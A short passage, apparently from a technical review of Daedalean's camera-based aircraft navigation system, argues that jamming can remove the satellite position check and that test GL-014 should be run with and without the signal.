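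A satellite-navigation position check is among the best complements to a camera, because glare does not affect it and it needs no training images. However, AIN lists navigation without satellite signals among the purposes of Daedalean's system. Jamming removes this check when the crew depends most on the camera. The ODD table should therefore include loss of the satellite signal as a system-health parameter, and the suite should run GL-014 with and without the signal.
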